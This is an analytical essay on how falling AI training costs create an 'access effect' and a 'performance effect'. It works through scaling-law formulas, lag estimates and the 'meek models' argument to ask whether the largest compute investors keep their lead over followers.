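# Access Effect and Performance Effect: Do the Largest Compute Investors Keep Their Lead as AI Capabilities Spread?

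## Training compute, efficiency and the developers being compared

The access effect and the performance effect both result from the falling cost of training artificial intelligence (AI) models. The access effect is that, over time, a developer can spend less to train a model to a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a developer can train a better-performing model for the same amount of money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) use the two terms in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* to work out who gains when training gets cheaper. They adapted the terms from a 2020 paper by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe about AI systems that learn from less data.

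Suppose that the cost of training a given model falls to a quarter each year. A model that takes $100 million to train today would take about $1.6 million in three years, which many more companies could afford. But the firm that spent the $100 million could spend it again three years later, with cheaper chips and better methods, and train a much stronger model than the one its new competitors could then afford. Whether the leading firms keep their lead therefore also depends on how much a model improves with extra compute and on who keeps paying for it.

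### What more training compute buys

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A language model trains by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Both steps consist of arithmetic, and a developer who can afford more of it can give the model more parameters, more text, or both.

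Training compute varies widely between models. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from the same year, took roughly a thousand times as much, and its successor GPT-4 was probably the first model to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

Extra compute improves models in a fairly regular way, and researchers call the regularity a scaling law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a common form of it:

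L = A·C^(−α) + L₀

Here C is training compute and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because human text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to real training runs, and α determines how fast the loss falls towards L₀ as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7.

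With those values, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP ends at a loss of about 2.55, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 8% for the correct token. A run of 10²² FLOP ends at 2.12, and one of 10²⁴ at 1.90, or about 15%. Under this formula, each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the remaining distance to the floor, so more compute always lowers the loss, but by less each time. The first hundredfold increase lowers it by 0.43, and the second by only 0.21, though the second takes a hundred times as much additional compute. Much of the disagreement about whether leaders stay ahead is about how much this flattening matters.

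The formula should be used with care because it describes one way of training on one kind of text, and loss is only a stand-in for usefulness. In the extended version of their paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish performance, a hard metric such as loss or accuracy on a test set, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the real world. Performance tends to improve smoothly, while a capability such as solving coding problems may appear suddenly. Chips alone also don't produce a good model, since large training runs are hard to engineer and require enough data and skilled people.

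### Cheaper operations, and fewer of them

Two separate things bring down the cost of training. One is hardware price performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. Newer chips often cost more than old ones, but they are faster by a much larger factor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares two chips from the manufacturer Nvidia: after inflation the recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016, and it has roughly 200 times the computing performance, so that a dollar goes about 37 times as far. (These are peak figures from specification sheets; real workloads can do rather differently.)

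The other is algorithmic efficiency, or how much performance a given number of training operations yields. It rises when someone finds a way to reach the same loss with fewer operations. The switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was one such improvement. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because the usual estimates also include gains from better training data. Epoch AI suspects that better data, from filtering and from text generated by other models, may account for most of the measured gain.

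Hardware price performance and algorithmic efficiency multiply together. Pilz and colleagues write this as one function inside another, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Hardware price performance converts an investment of i dollars into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithmic efficiency converts those operations into performance, p. They call the whole conversion from dollars to performance compute efficiency.

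Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who spends $1,000 on a training run. At roughly 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, that buys 10²⁰ FLOP. They assume that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8, for a combined factor of 3.9, though measured rates are much less certain. After five years, the same $1,000 buys 5.4 times as many operations, and each operation is as effective as 172 were at the start. The combined gain is about 930-fold, which lowers the loss in the formula above from 2.55 to 1.99.

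In such a case, the formula uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. The developer in the example runs 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations in year five, but its effective compute is about 9.3 × 10²², because getting the same result with year-zero methods would have taken that many operations. The measure is fully accurate only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, and some improvements appear to save much more in large ones.

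ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition, provides a real example. The Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* tracked the lowest cost of training a classifier that labels 93% of the images correctly, which fell from $1,112.60 in 2017 to $4.60 in 2021. That is a factor of about 240 (the report gives 223), or nearly fourfold a year. In 2021, someone with $5 could train a system that had cost over $1,000 four years earlier, and someone with $1,000 could pay for a training run about 240 times the size of one the same money bought in 2017. These are the lowest prices on one small, fixed task, though, and the cost of matching a large language model may not fall at the same speed.

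### Training a model and running it

A developer trains a model once, perhaps with later rounds of refinement, and then runs it every time somebody uses it. Running a model, called inference, has its own costs. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put the cost of an average task at $0.21 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A customer who pays those prices gets a kind of access to a model that was very expensive to train, but only for as long as the seller allows it. The access effect instead concerns the ability to train an equivalent model oneself.

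Large developers use their chips both to develop models and to run them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. Quoted training costs therefore leave out most of what a developer spends on research and development compute.

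### Measuring the frontier

The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given date. It rises in steps as new models overtake earlier ones, and the lead can pass from one company to another. Epoch AI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale for comparing models, show the frontier rising from 142.7 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) to 144.6 in March 2025 (Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 147.1 in April 2025 (OpenAI's o3).

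Such an index exists because single tests wear out. Once the best models all score near 100% on a benchmark, it cannot tell them apart, and a hard benchmark on which everyone scores zero is no better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

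score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability (not compute), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the steepness of the curve for that benchmark. The function σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

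The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to newer data. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. The obvious weakness is that the index assumes one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index would understate how far behind those models are.

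The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine evaluations, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Every component has a maximum score, so the index is a bounded metric, and a leader near the top has little room to increase its lead. Artificial Analysis also changes the tests from time to time. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model results, warns that a difference between scores from two versions may come from the tests as well as the models.

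Many comparisons set closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, against open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. Two much larger open-weight models, GLM-5.2 with 753 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion, scored one point higher. These scores come from an earlier version of the index and aren't comparable with current ones. Parameter counts are thus a poor guide to capability, and they don't measure training compute either, since a developer can train a small model for a very long time.

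### Three groups of developers

Pilz and colleagues sort developers by what they can spend. Large compute investors spend heavily on training compute to advance the frontier. Secondary developers can make significant investments but do not try to advance the frontier, such as a big company that builds AI tools into its products. Compute-limited actors are individuals, small collaborations and academic researchers. A follower is any developer with a smaller budget than the large compute investors, so the term covers both secondary developers and compute-limited actors.

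Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five large compute investors used at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Its median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million), so the order of the top two is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

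MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), two Chinese companies that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, are useful examples of secondary developers because they had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu report research and development compute of $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, each over a twelve-month period ending in 2025. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). MiniMax and Z.ai fit the definition of a secondary developer imperfectly, since both publish general-purpose models and would presumably like to reach the frontier. They are in the second group because of the size of their budgets.

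The $1,000 developer of Gundlach and colleagues is a convenient stand-in for compute-limited actors, which in practice are usually university groups. What these groups can do depends heavily on the field. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Pilz and colleagues put AlphaFold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and at the rate Gundlach and colleagues assume, the operations for a final training run of that size would cost only about $1,000. No university group could have come close to reproducing GPT-4, which took a hundred thousand times as much compute.

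Pilz and colleagues first assume that each group's spending stays constant, efficiency gains reach everyone at once, and developers have only the models they train themselves. Anthropic's budget and the free download of GLM-5.2 don't fit these assumptions, but the simplified case isolates the effect of cheaper training.

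## The access effect and the performance effect as one shift of a curve

Pilz and colleagues took the structure of this simplified case from an earlier model about data, which large AI firms have far more of than their rivals. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) found that methods able to learn from less data let smaller firms build systems they couldn't build before, but also improve the systems of the largest firms, which may have more to gain from the improvement. Such methods therefore won't necessarily reduce the largest firms' advantage.

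### The original model

Tucker and colleagues describe a machine learning system by a function f, which takes a quantity of training data d and returns the system's performance. They make two assumptions about it. One is that more data always improves performance:

d′ > d ⟹ f(d′) > f(d)

The other is that returns eventually diminish. Beyond some quantity m, a fixed amount of extra data Δ helps less the more data a developer already has:

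f(d′ + Δ) − f(d′) < f(d + Δ) − f(d), for d′ > d > m

The reasoning is that the millionth example of something is less informative than the first.

Real systems follow these rules only roughly. Tucker and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers enlarged the dataset but not the model, and performance barely improved. They also say their assumptions are stronger than the argument needs. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, make the weaker assumption that performance never falls as training compute grows, since a developer whose bigger training run goes badly can discard the result and keep the old model.

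A gain in data efficiency replaces f with a better function, and Tucker and colleagues consider three forms it might take. The additive form, f(d + c), is equivalent to giving every developer c extra examples. It suits transfer learning, in which a developer trains a system on one large dataset before adapting it to a task with little data. In the multiplicative form, f(a·d) with a > 1, d examples give the performance that a·d examples gave before. Better sensors might have this effect, as might active learning, in which the developer picks the most informative examples. The general form, f(g(d)), covers both, since g can be any continuous increasing function with g(d) > d.

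The form matters a good deal for competition. A firm might have 1,000,000 labelled images and its rival 10,000. If both receive another 1,000,000, they have 2,000,000 and 1,010,000, and the gap shrinks from a hundredfold to about twofold. If each image instead becomes ten times as informative, they have the equivalent of 10,000,000 and 100,000, and the gap is still a hundredfold. Under the general form the gap can even widen, for instance to about 158-fold if g(d) = d^1.1.

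Cheaper training mostly resembles the multiplicative form. A chip that performs twice as many operations per dollar doubles the compute that any budget can buy. Epoch AI makes the same point about better methods, noting that if both sides gain equally, a developer with a tenth of the compute still has a tenth. A free model that anyone can build on is the closest to an additive gain. Algorithmic improvements that save proportionally more in larger training runs behave more like d^1.1.

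The performance effect and the access effect hold for all three forms. The same data now gives better performance (the performance effect) because g(d) exceeds d and more data always helps, so f(g(d)) is greater than f(d). A developer can also match the old performance with less data (the access effect) because g is continuous, so g(d′) is still at least d for some d′ slightly smaller than d. Neither proof uses diminishing returns, which affect only the size of the improvement.

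The model also implies that a gain in data efficiency doesn't change the order of developers, as long as they all have the same algorithms and none acquires more data. A firm with more data than its rival before the gain has more effective data after it, so it still has the better system, though the rival may be closer behind. Tucker and colleagues conclude that improved data efficiency would make no difference in a pure winner-take-all market, where only being first counts.

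### One shift, read along two axes

Pilz and colleagues put dollars in the place of data. Their version says that compute efficiency, written f_c, improves over time at every level of investment i:

f_c(i, t + 1) > f_c(i, t)

Tucker and colleagues compare the situation before and after a single improvement, whereas Pilz and colleagues consider repeated improvements. They also assume that developers have enough training data to use the extra compute.

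On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, Pilz and colleagues describe the access effect as a shift of the curve to the left and the performance effect as a shift upwards. Both describe the same movement of the curve, rather than two opposing forces, one helping followers and the other helping leaders. Suppose that a dollar now buys the performance that g dollars bought a year ago, where g > 1, so that the old curve f(i) becomes f(g·i). The performance that used to require spending i now requires only i/g, which puts the new curve to the left of the old one, and it is also higher because spending i now yields f(g·i).

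As an illustration, the rates of Gundlach and colleagues give g = 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92. Under the scaling law, a year of progress then cuts the cost of reaching a loss of 2.55 from $1,000 to $255, and the cost of reaching a loss of 2.12 from $100,000 to $25,500. The access effect is a saving of about three quarters at both levels. A developer that keeps spending $1,000 lowers its loss from 2.55 to 2.39, while one that keeps spending $100,000 lowers its loss from 2.12 to 2.04. The performance effect is half as large for the richer developer because it is already on a flatter part of the curve.

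The curve alone doesn't show which effect dominates, because the access effect is an amount of money, the performance effect is an amount of performance, and the curve gives no way to convert one into the other. The answer depends on further facts, including whether people care about a fixed level of capability or about who is ahead. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats this as the main consideration in judging how far efficiency gains weaken regulation that works through control of chips. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets" in policy. Finding out how advanced AI has become is a frontier target, and a government can pursue it by concentrating on the few developers with the largest computing clusters. Keeping a novice from engineering smallpox is a fixed-capability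 target, which gets harder to meet every year as training becomes cheaper.

The unit used to measure performance is also missing. It matters because a rich and a poor developer can converge on one metric and stay apart on a closely related one, as Fogelson and colleagues show.

DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that drew wide attention in early 2025 for its efficiency, illustrates both effects. DeepSeek trained it on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, are not surprised by the low compute, because the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling all along. They add that the gains which let a smaller company reach an existing capability will probably also let others build more powerful systems on larger clusters. I think the "probably" is needed, because others can build those systems this way only if DeepSeek's methods still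 work in much larger training runs and the owners of the larger clusters can adopt them.

Efficiency gains may also change how much developers want to spend, which depends on the value of an additional unit of input. Tucker and colleagues note that an additive gain lowers this marginal value, because extra data is then added to a larger stock. A multiplicative gain raises it only for some curves, although Tucker and colleagues say, citing the chain rule, that it raises it in general. If the gain multiplies the input d by a, the derivative of f(a·d) is a·f′(a·d). The factor a makes this larger, but with diminishing returns f′(a·d) is smaller than f′(d), so the marginal value can rise or fall. It rises if performance grows with the square root of the input, and stays the same if performance grows with the logarithm. Under the scaling law of Gundlach and colleagues it falls. After a year's gain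 of 3.92, one more dollar added to the same budget lowers the loss by about 19% less than it did before. Cheaper training therefore doesn't automatically give leaders a reason to increase their budgets, at least if their goal is a lower loss.

### Three developers and one capability

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the shift with a large compute investor, a secondary developer and a compute-limited actor, whose budgets differ widely. They suppose that a model gains a useful "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. At time t = 0, none of the three can afford to train such a model. By t = 1, training has become cheap enough for the large compute investor to reach X, while the other two have improved but still fall short. The secondary developer reaches X at t = 2, and the compute-limited actor, perhaps a single individual, at t = 3. By then the two richer developers can train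 models well beyond the threshold. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the paper by Heim and Pilz, adds a more demanding Capability Y, which the large compute investor has already reached when the secondary developer reaches X.

Pilz and colleagues draw three conclusions from the example. The first is that large compute investors discover new capabilities before anyone else. They cite GPT-4, which showed abilities in mathematical reasoning and coding that nobody had seen in earlier models. This conclusion is almost built into their curve model, because developers who share one curve must rank in performance exactly as they rank in spending. In practice there are exceptions, and Pilz and colleagues mention companies whose smaller language models fell well short of GPT-4 on general benchmarks but beat it in niches such as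 finance and coding assistance. If Capability X lies in such a niche, a specialised developer might reach it first, or at least at a much lower cost.

Their second conclusion is that access expands over time and eventually includes individuals. This does not follow from the inequality above alone, which shows only that efficiency keeps rising. If the yearly gains were 100%, 50%, 25% and so on, halving each time, efficiency would rise every year, but the total gain would never exceed a factor of about 4.8. A developer with a tenth of the necessary budget would then never reach X. The conclusion holds if the gains continue at roughly their past rate for long enough.

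The third conclusion is that large compute investors can keep their advantage while access expands, because the efficiency gain that brings a follower to the old frontier usually raises the frontier too. Pilz and colleagues say this holds only if the extra performance is still valuable, and it may not be if performance has a ceiling.

Scharre (2024) reaches a similar view in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* by projecting trends in cost and compute. Scharre expects any given capability to spread within a few years, and wealthy developers to maintain a relative advantage if they keep training larger models. In the three-developer example, the leader does this without raising its budget, because the same money buys more operations every year.

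The example rests on the three simplifying assumptions of constant budgets, equally shared efficiency gains and no access to other developers' models. In reality the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others, and they keep some of their algorithmic discoveries secret. Both facts put them further ahead than the example suggests. The last assumption errs in the other direction, since companies sell access to their models and sometimes publish the parameters. A published model works rather like Tucker's additive gain. If it saved every developer 10²⁴ FLOP, a leader with 10²⁵ FLOP of its own and a follower with 10²³ would find the hundredfold gap between them reduced to tenfold. (That is generous to the leader, which may have no use for a weaker model.)

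The example also assumes that every developer is on the same curve. A developer with worse data or less experienced engineers gets less out of each dollar, and would reach X later than its budget implies.

### How long a follower waits

The three-developer example gives an order of events but no dates, and Pilz and colleagues warn that they make no claim about the slope of the curve in their graphs. We can still calculate the lag from their assumptions if we also assume that efficiency grows by the same factor at every level of spending. Their paper does not include this calculation. The rates used here are the historical ones that Gundlach and colleagues assume, and are only illustrative.

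Let the leader spend B_L on a training run and the follower B_F, and let a dollar buy g times as much effective compute each year. After τ years the follower's budget is worth B_F·g^τ of today's dollars. The follower matches the leader's present model when this equals B_L, which gives:

τ = ln(B_L / B_F) / ln g

With g = 3.92, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget waits 2.30 / 1.37, or about 1.7 years. One with a hundredth of the budget waits about 3.4 years, and each further factor of ten in the budget gap adds 1.7 years. A leader that doubles its budget extends its lead by only about six months.

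To apply these numbers to Capability X, suppose that X would cost $300 million today. The large compute investor, which can spend $100 million, reaches X after about ten months, the secondary developer, with $10 million, after two and a half years, and the smallest developer, with $100,000, after almost six. The threefold gap between X's cost today and the large compute investor's budget adds the same ten months to each developer's wait, so it doesn't affect the lags between them.

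Budgets have not stayed constant, however. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute used to train deep learning models grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. They divide this by the hardware factor of 1.4 and get a yearly growth in investment of 3.57. To allow for growing budgets, let k be the yearly growth factor of the follower's budget, and take B_L and B_F as the two budgets on the day the leader reaches a capability. The lag is then:

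τ = ln(B_L / B_F) / ln(g·k)

In the formula, once the leader has reached a capability, the follower's wait depends on how far behind the follower is on that day and how fast the follower's effective compute grows. The leader's later spending doesn't affect the wait.

If both budgets grow 3.57-fold a year, the follower's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and covers a tenfold gap in about 10 months. If only the leader's budget grows, k is 1, and the ratio B_L / B_F grows 3.57-fold each year until the leader reaches the capability. Each of those years adds ln 3.57 / ln 3.92, or about 0.9 years, to the lag.

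| Budgets | Lag if the gap is tenfold today | Lag if the gap is a hundredfold today |
|---|---|---|
| Both constant | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| Both grow 3.57-fold a year | 10 months | 21 months |
| Only the leader's grows; leader reaches the capability in one year | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| Only the leader's grows; leader reaches the capability in three years | 4.5 years | 6.2 years |

The follower can be only a short time behind and still have much less compute than the leader. When both budgets are constant, the lag is 1.7 years. When both grow, it is only 10 months, because the whole field is moving faster. In both cases the follower has a tenth of the leader's effective compute at every moment. The lag also doesn't depend on the shape of the performance curve. If returns to compute diminish, the follower waits just as long, though the difference in performance during the wait may be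 small.

How fast the lag grows also depends on whether it is measured against the leader's timeline or the follower's. The 0.9-year figure is the increase in lag between two capabilities that the leader reaches one year apart. The follower reaches them about 1.9 years apart, so someone who checks each year how old the frontier model is that the follower has just matched would see that age rise by only about half a year each time.

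Spending can't grow 3.57-fold a year for very long, because that would turn a $100 million training run into one of about $58 billion within five years. Scharre uses a slower rate, at which the cost of the largest training runs doubles roughly every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. If the leader's budget alone grew at that rate, each year would add about 0.6 years to the lag instead of 0.9.

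As for g, Scharre estimates that the cost of training to a given capability falls roughly a thousandfold in five years, which implies a wait of 1.7 years for a tenfold gap, the same as above. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Scharre relies heavily on Epoch AI's measurements of past progress, as do Gundlach and colleagues. Scharre's uncertainty ranges are also wide. Algorithmic efficiency might double every 5.3 to 13 months, and hardware price performance every 1.6 to 2.9 years. A tenfold gap takes about 14 months to cover if both are at the fast end, and over two and a half years if both are at the slow end.

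*The Closing Window* (2026) reports other estimates that vary even more widely, with the compute needed to reach a given capability falling between threefold and sixtyfold a year. If hardware still improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, the tenfold lag would be about 1.6 years at the threefold rate and just over six months at the sixtyfold rate.

A few real cases allow a rough check of the formula. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and Pilz and colleagues report that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Those two years are fairly close to the formula's 1.7. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fit much less well. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for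 o1. At 2.8-fold a year, better algorithms would take about 2.2 years to save that much compute. But DeepSeek released R1 within months of o1, which had already shown that the approach worked, and R1 came close to o1 on at least some benchmarks.

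## When the performance gap closes and when it persists

The shape of the performance curve determines how much worse a follower's models are while it waits, but not how long it waits. A leader with ten times the compute stays clearly better if the curve keeps climbing, but if it flattens, the follower may be nearly as good while still years behind.

### Performance ceilings

In the simplest case, the performance curve stops rising. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, which can be technical or practical. At a technical ceiling, the model has extracted all the relevant information from its training data, so more compute no longer reduces its errors. They cite a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues, who found this only in a toy experiment and suggested that most applications were still far from it. At a practical ceiling, measured performance still improves but usefulness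 doesn't. For example, a device that responds to a fixed list of voice commands doesn't become more useful by recognising rare words better.

A ceiling weakens the performance effect but does not change the access effect. Suppose that reaching the ceiling on some task costs $100 million today, and that the cost again falls 3.92-fold a year. A leader with $100 million has already reached it, so cheaper training does not improve its model further. A follower with $1 million has to wait about 3.4 years, the same wait as without a ceiling. It then matches the leader, which would have kept improving during those years if there were no ceiling.

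In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) suspects that many everyday uses are already close to a practical ceiling. Raffel compares language models to passenger aircraft, which got faster for decades and then stopped, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the cost and noise of supersonic flight. In one of Raffel's examples, Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a small display bug. The model built a framework for running the app and taking screenshots, and ended up changing two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done better.

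This is plausible for small bug fixes and taco recipes (another of Raffel's examples). But a practical ceiling applies to a particular task, and people can move on to harder ones. A programmer whose model fixes every small bug may start asking it for whole applications, where the better model still has an advantage. A ceiling on one use is therefore weak evidence that the gap will close across the field.

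### The meek models argument

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the gap will close even without a hard ceiling, because of diminishing returns. They compare a leader with their $1,000 developer, whom they call "meek". Both start with that budget, but only the leader's grows, by a factor of 3.57 a year. Hardware and algorithms improve equally for both. Under the scaling law, the difference between their losses after t years is:

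ΔL = A[(g_h·g_alg)^t·C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_h·g_alg·g_i)^t·C₀]^(−α)

The first term is the meek developer's distance from the irreducible loss L₀, and the second is the leader's. L₀ cancels out. C₀ is the starting compute of 10²⁰ FLOP. The yearly growth factors are g_h = 1.4 for hardware, g_alg = 2.8 for algorithms, and g_i = 3.57 for the leader's investment. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

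The gap starts at zero. It grows as the leader gets down the steep part of the curve first, then closes because the leader has almost nothing left to gain. With α = 0.155, the leader's distance from the floor shrinks by 34% a year and the meek developer's by 19%. The gap can never be larger than the meek developer's distance, which keeps shrinking by 19% a year however much the leader spends.

| Year | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Lag of the meek developer |
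|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $581,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $338 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $196 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

Setting the derivative of ΔL to zero gives the time of the peak:

t* = ln[ln(g_h·g_alg·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_alg)] / (α·ln g_i)

With these rates, the two inner logarithms are 2.64 and 1.37. Their ratio is 1.93, and the logarithm of that is 0.66. Dividing by 0.155 × 1.27 gives a peak at about 3.3 years. Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* reports a peak after roughly five years, which doesn't match the formula. The difference matters little because the gap in year five is still over 90% of its maximum.

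The exponent α matters much more. An earlier estimate of the scaling law, from 2020, had α = 0.057, which puts the peak at about 9 years (Gundlach and colleagues say about 10). Time appears in the equation only in the product αt, so with the smaller exponent the entire rise and fall takes 2.7 times as long.

The timeline for the performance gap starts in the last year that the meek developer's budget could match the state of the art. Gundlach and colleagues put that year at 2017 for a budget of $1,000. For a budget of $25,000 to $50,000, which is what OpenAI's GPT-2 cost in 2019, they expect the leaders' advantage to peak in the early to mid 2020s.

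In the last two columns of the table, the gap in loss eventually shrinks while the lag grows. In year ten the meek developer matches a model that the leader had in year 5.2, and in year fifteen one that the leader had in year 7.8. Between those years, the lag grows by over two years and the gap in loss shrinks by more than half. Fogelson and colleagues write the relation as meek(t) = frontier(ρt), where ρ is the ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates. They get ρ ≈ 0.55 from slightly different rates than the table, which uses 0.52. Because ρ is below one, the meek developer keeps falling further behind in time, on any metric. Reports that small developers are catching up in loss may therefore describe the same models as reports that they are falling behind in time.

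### Whether a small difference in loss matters

Loss doesn't directly measure how useful a model is to buyers, so Gundlach and colleagues translate it into other measures, including scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They fit an S-shaped curve to the relation between loss and score, and the gap in scores again starts small, grows and then closes. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer but is smaller at its peak. The smaller peak is partly an artefact, because no model in their data scored above 80% and their fitted curve levels off there. The probability of five correct answers in a row therefore can't exceed 0.8⁵, or 33%.

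They also ask how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. If the observer accepts a 5% chance of error, the expected number of tokens is about 2.65 / ΔL. This number rises as the gap closes, which they take as support for convergence. But the observer needs only about 13 tokens at the peak of the gap, about 30 in year ten, and about 80, or a few sentences, in year fifteen. A human reader would need far more, since the ideal observer sees the exact probability that each model gave to each token, but the calculation hardly shows that the models have become indistinguishable.

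Average loss can also hide important differences. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic. A model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict a very small share of the tokens in ordinary text, so learning those rules barely changes its average loss.

Their empirical results are mixed. Using scores from Artificial Analysis, they compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had narrowed quickly. This helps customers with small budgets, but it doesn't test the claim about training, because a model that is cheap to run may have been very expensive to train. They had no compute figures for training, so they used the number of parameters as a rough proxy. On that measure the gap looked constant or even growing, and they conclude that "the data looks inconclusive".

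The predicted timing also fits the data poorly. They take 2023 as the year when models with 7 billion parameters were state of the art, so they expect the gap for such models to peak around 2027, but the largest gap in their data occurred in 2023–2024. The mismatch may come from the start date. GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and starting from that year would move the predicted peak to about 2023. But a prediction that depends so much on the start date is hard to test with a few years of data.

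### Meek and mighty metrics

Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes all three authors of the original argument, ask which performance measures behave like loss. They consider any metric P that never falls as effective compute C grows, and call it meek if

P(bᵗ·C₀) − P(aᵗ·C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every starting compute C₀ and all growth factors b > a > 1. Here b would be the leader's 14-fold growth and a the meek developer's 3.92-fold growth. A metric that isn't meek is "mighty". On a mighty metric the leader keeps an advantage forever, though the advantage need not grow.

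Every bounded metric is meek. Both developers' compute grows without end, so their scores keep rising toward the same upper limit. Their scores on a test capped at 100% will therefore eventually converge, whatever the test measures.

For metrics without a maximum, the boundary is log log C. A metric P(C) that grows smoothly enough is meek exactly when P(C) / log log C tends to zero. The logarithm of the leader's compute is roughly t·log b, and the logarithm of the meek developer's is roughly t·log a. The difference between these logarithms grows every year, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so the gap in a metric equal to log log C approaches a constant. The gap closes for metrics that grow more slowly than log log C and persists for those that grow faster.

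Very few quantities grow as slowly as log log C, which (with natural logarithms) rises only from 3.83 to 4.09 when C increases a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP. An unbounded metric can be meek, such as the square root of log log C, but those researchers use for training compute mostly grow with log C or a power of C. In practice, whether the gap closes usually depends on whether the metric has a maximum.

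Fogelson and colleagues show that many capabilities have at least two natural metrics, which limits how useful that rule is.

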